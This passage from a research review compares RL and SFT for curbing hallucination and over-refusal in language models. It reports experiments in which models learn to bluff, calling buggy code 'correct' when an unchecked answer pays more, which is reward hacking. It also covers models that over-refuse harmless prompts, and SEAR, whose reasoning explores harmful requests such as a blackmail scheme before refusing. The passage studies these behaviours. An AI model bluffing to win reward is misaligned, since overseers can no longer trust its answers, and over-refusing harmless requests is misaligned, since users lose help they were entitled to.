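All these results depend on a grader that has the right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when the grader can check only one kind of answer. They asked a model whether a Python function was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it could answer "correct". Tests can't prove a program correct, so the model received a reward of $b$ for "correct" without any check, and $r$ for a counterexample that worked.

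If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$ and each working one is rewarded with $r$, answering "buggy" for a buggy program brings an average reward of $pr$. Bluffing, or calling that program correct, brings more once the reward $b$ for an unchecked "correct" exceeds $pr$. One of the code models had a $p$ of 0.735, so with $r = 1$ any $b$ above about 0.74 should teach it to bluff. Across seven conditions covering code, logic and maths, no run with $b$ below the threshold ended in bluffing. Some runs with $b$ slightly above it also stayed honest, because the model's counterexamples or proofs improved fast enough for honest answers to bring more reward than bluffing.

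That improvement depended on the grader. On a logic task just below the threshold, all four runs with a real grader recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. When the researchers replaced the grader with random rewards of the same average size, all four runs ended up bluffing.

Setting the reward for the checked answer too high caused the opposite error. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Over-refusal arises in the same way, because a large reward for catching harmful requests makes the model classify harmless ones as harmful.

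The unanswerable maths problems had a grading flaw too. Shi and colleagues had a language model write them, and two of the researchers found that about 87% of a hand-checked sample met the standard. Some of the rest were presumably solvable, so RL would have penalised correct answers to them.

### RL on harmful requests

For harmful requests, the closest comparison with SFT comes from Kim and Kumar's *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). Several developers use RL to train models to reason about a request before answering, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Kim and Kumar argue that these methods reduce over-refusal only partly, because the model often uses its reasoning just to endorse a decision it has already made. When they gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts, the models rarely considered how to comply in their reasoning. When they did, their answers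 also tended to be harmful.

Their method, SEAR, rewards the reasoning and the final answer separately. On harmful prompts, it rewards the reasoning for exploring the harmful request, up to a cap, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, it rewards the whole response for being helpful. When they instead applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts.

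They score each model by how often it resists two automated attacks and how often it answers harmless prompts that look harmful, and combine the two rates with a quadratic mean:

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| RL, reward for a safe answer only | 0.892 |
| RL, summed rewards | 0.910 |
| SEAR, separate rewards | 0.930 |

These differences are smaller than they may look, because a model that refused everything would score 0.71 on this scale. Each model's weights are averaged from four training runs, so the scores don't show how much separate runs would vary.

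The SFT baseline used the same prompts and starting model as RL. Its demonstrations began with harmful reasoning and then turned to a safe answer. Kim and Kumar report that it over-refused and generalised less well than RL, especially under attack. I expect their setup explains at least some of this gap, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that the negative signal helped. Other models wrote all the demonstrations, while the RL models learned from their own responses. The researchers also chose the SFT checkpoint by its loss on held-out demonstrations, which is a poor predictor of how a model behaves.

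Qi and colleagues found that models often fail to recover once an answer has started badly, and SEAR does better on this weakness. Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model and scored the safety of the final answer from 0 to 1. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR scored 0.901, ordinary RL 0.869 and the much larger Qwen 3 32B 0.752. However, SEAR writes harmful reasoning by design, and users would see it if a developer showed them the model's reasoning. In one published example, SEAR goes through the steps of a blackmail scheme before refusing to help.

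### The penalty, or the model's own answers?

Unlike SFT, RL penalises bad answers and trains on text the model wrote itself. The experiments suggest that neither difference alone is enough to suppress hallucination.

Wei and colleagues also ran SFT on the model's own reasoning, without any penalty for bad answers. They kept samples that ended in the right answer, or in "I don't know" for questions the model never got right. This lowered Qwen's wrong answers from 61.4% to 48.4%, but Llama's rose from 53.1% to 56.8%. Their binary reward added a penalty and made both models hallucinate more than before training, because it penalized abstentions as much as false answers.

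A penalty can also fail when the preferred answer draws on information from outside the model's memory. Lin and colleagues ran DPO with biographies that the base model had written from retrieved passages as the preferred answers, and biographies from memory as the rejected ones. The model hallucinated more than it did after SFT on the retrieval-based biographies, probably because, as with SFT, the retrieved passages contained facts it didn't know. When both answers in each pair came from the model's own memory and were ranked by a factuality score, DPO made the model more accurate than SFT had.

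On-policy distillation partly tests the other ingredient, training on the model's own answers. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher supplies probabilities for each token. This often works better than SFT on the teacher's finished answers because the student gets corrections on mistakes it actually makes. But the method doesn't label any answer as false. The teacher's probabilities still push the student to answer questions that only the teacher can answer, so the guessing problem should remain.

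Zhu and colleagues found a way to use information about bad answers without any penalty in the loss. They worked with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They compared its answers with correct ones, in most cases using GPT-4 to find the mistakes, and turned each mistake into new demonstrations. If the model had taken a travel book for a recipe book, the new questions asked whether it was a travel book (yes) and whether it was a recipe book (no). They then ran ordinary SFT. The table adds up the improvements on three hallucination tests:

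| Training images | Plain SFT | Best of three DPO methods | SFT on corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book covers | −1.6 | +8.7 | +8.9 |
| Short captions | +2.4 | +7.8 | +9.9 |
| Long captions | +5.1 | +9.6 | +11.8 |

SFT on corrected mistakes did at least as well as DPO on all three sets, though the extra questions also gave SFT more training data. Zhu and colleagues found that preference training was better at preventing the worst answers. Mistakes about a picture are also easier to correct than gaps in memory, because the model can refer back to the picture. For an unknown birthplace, the equivalent demonstration would have to be "I don't know", which Recall Rewrite already produces.
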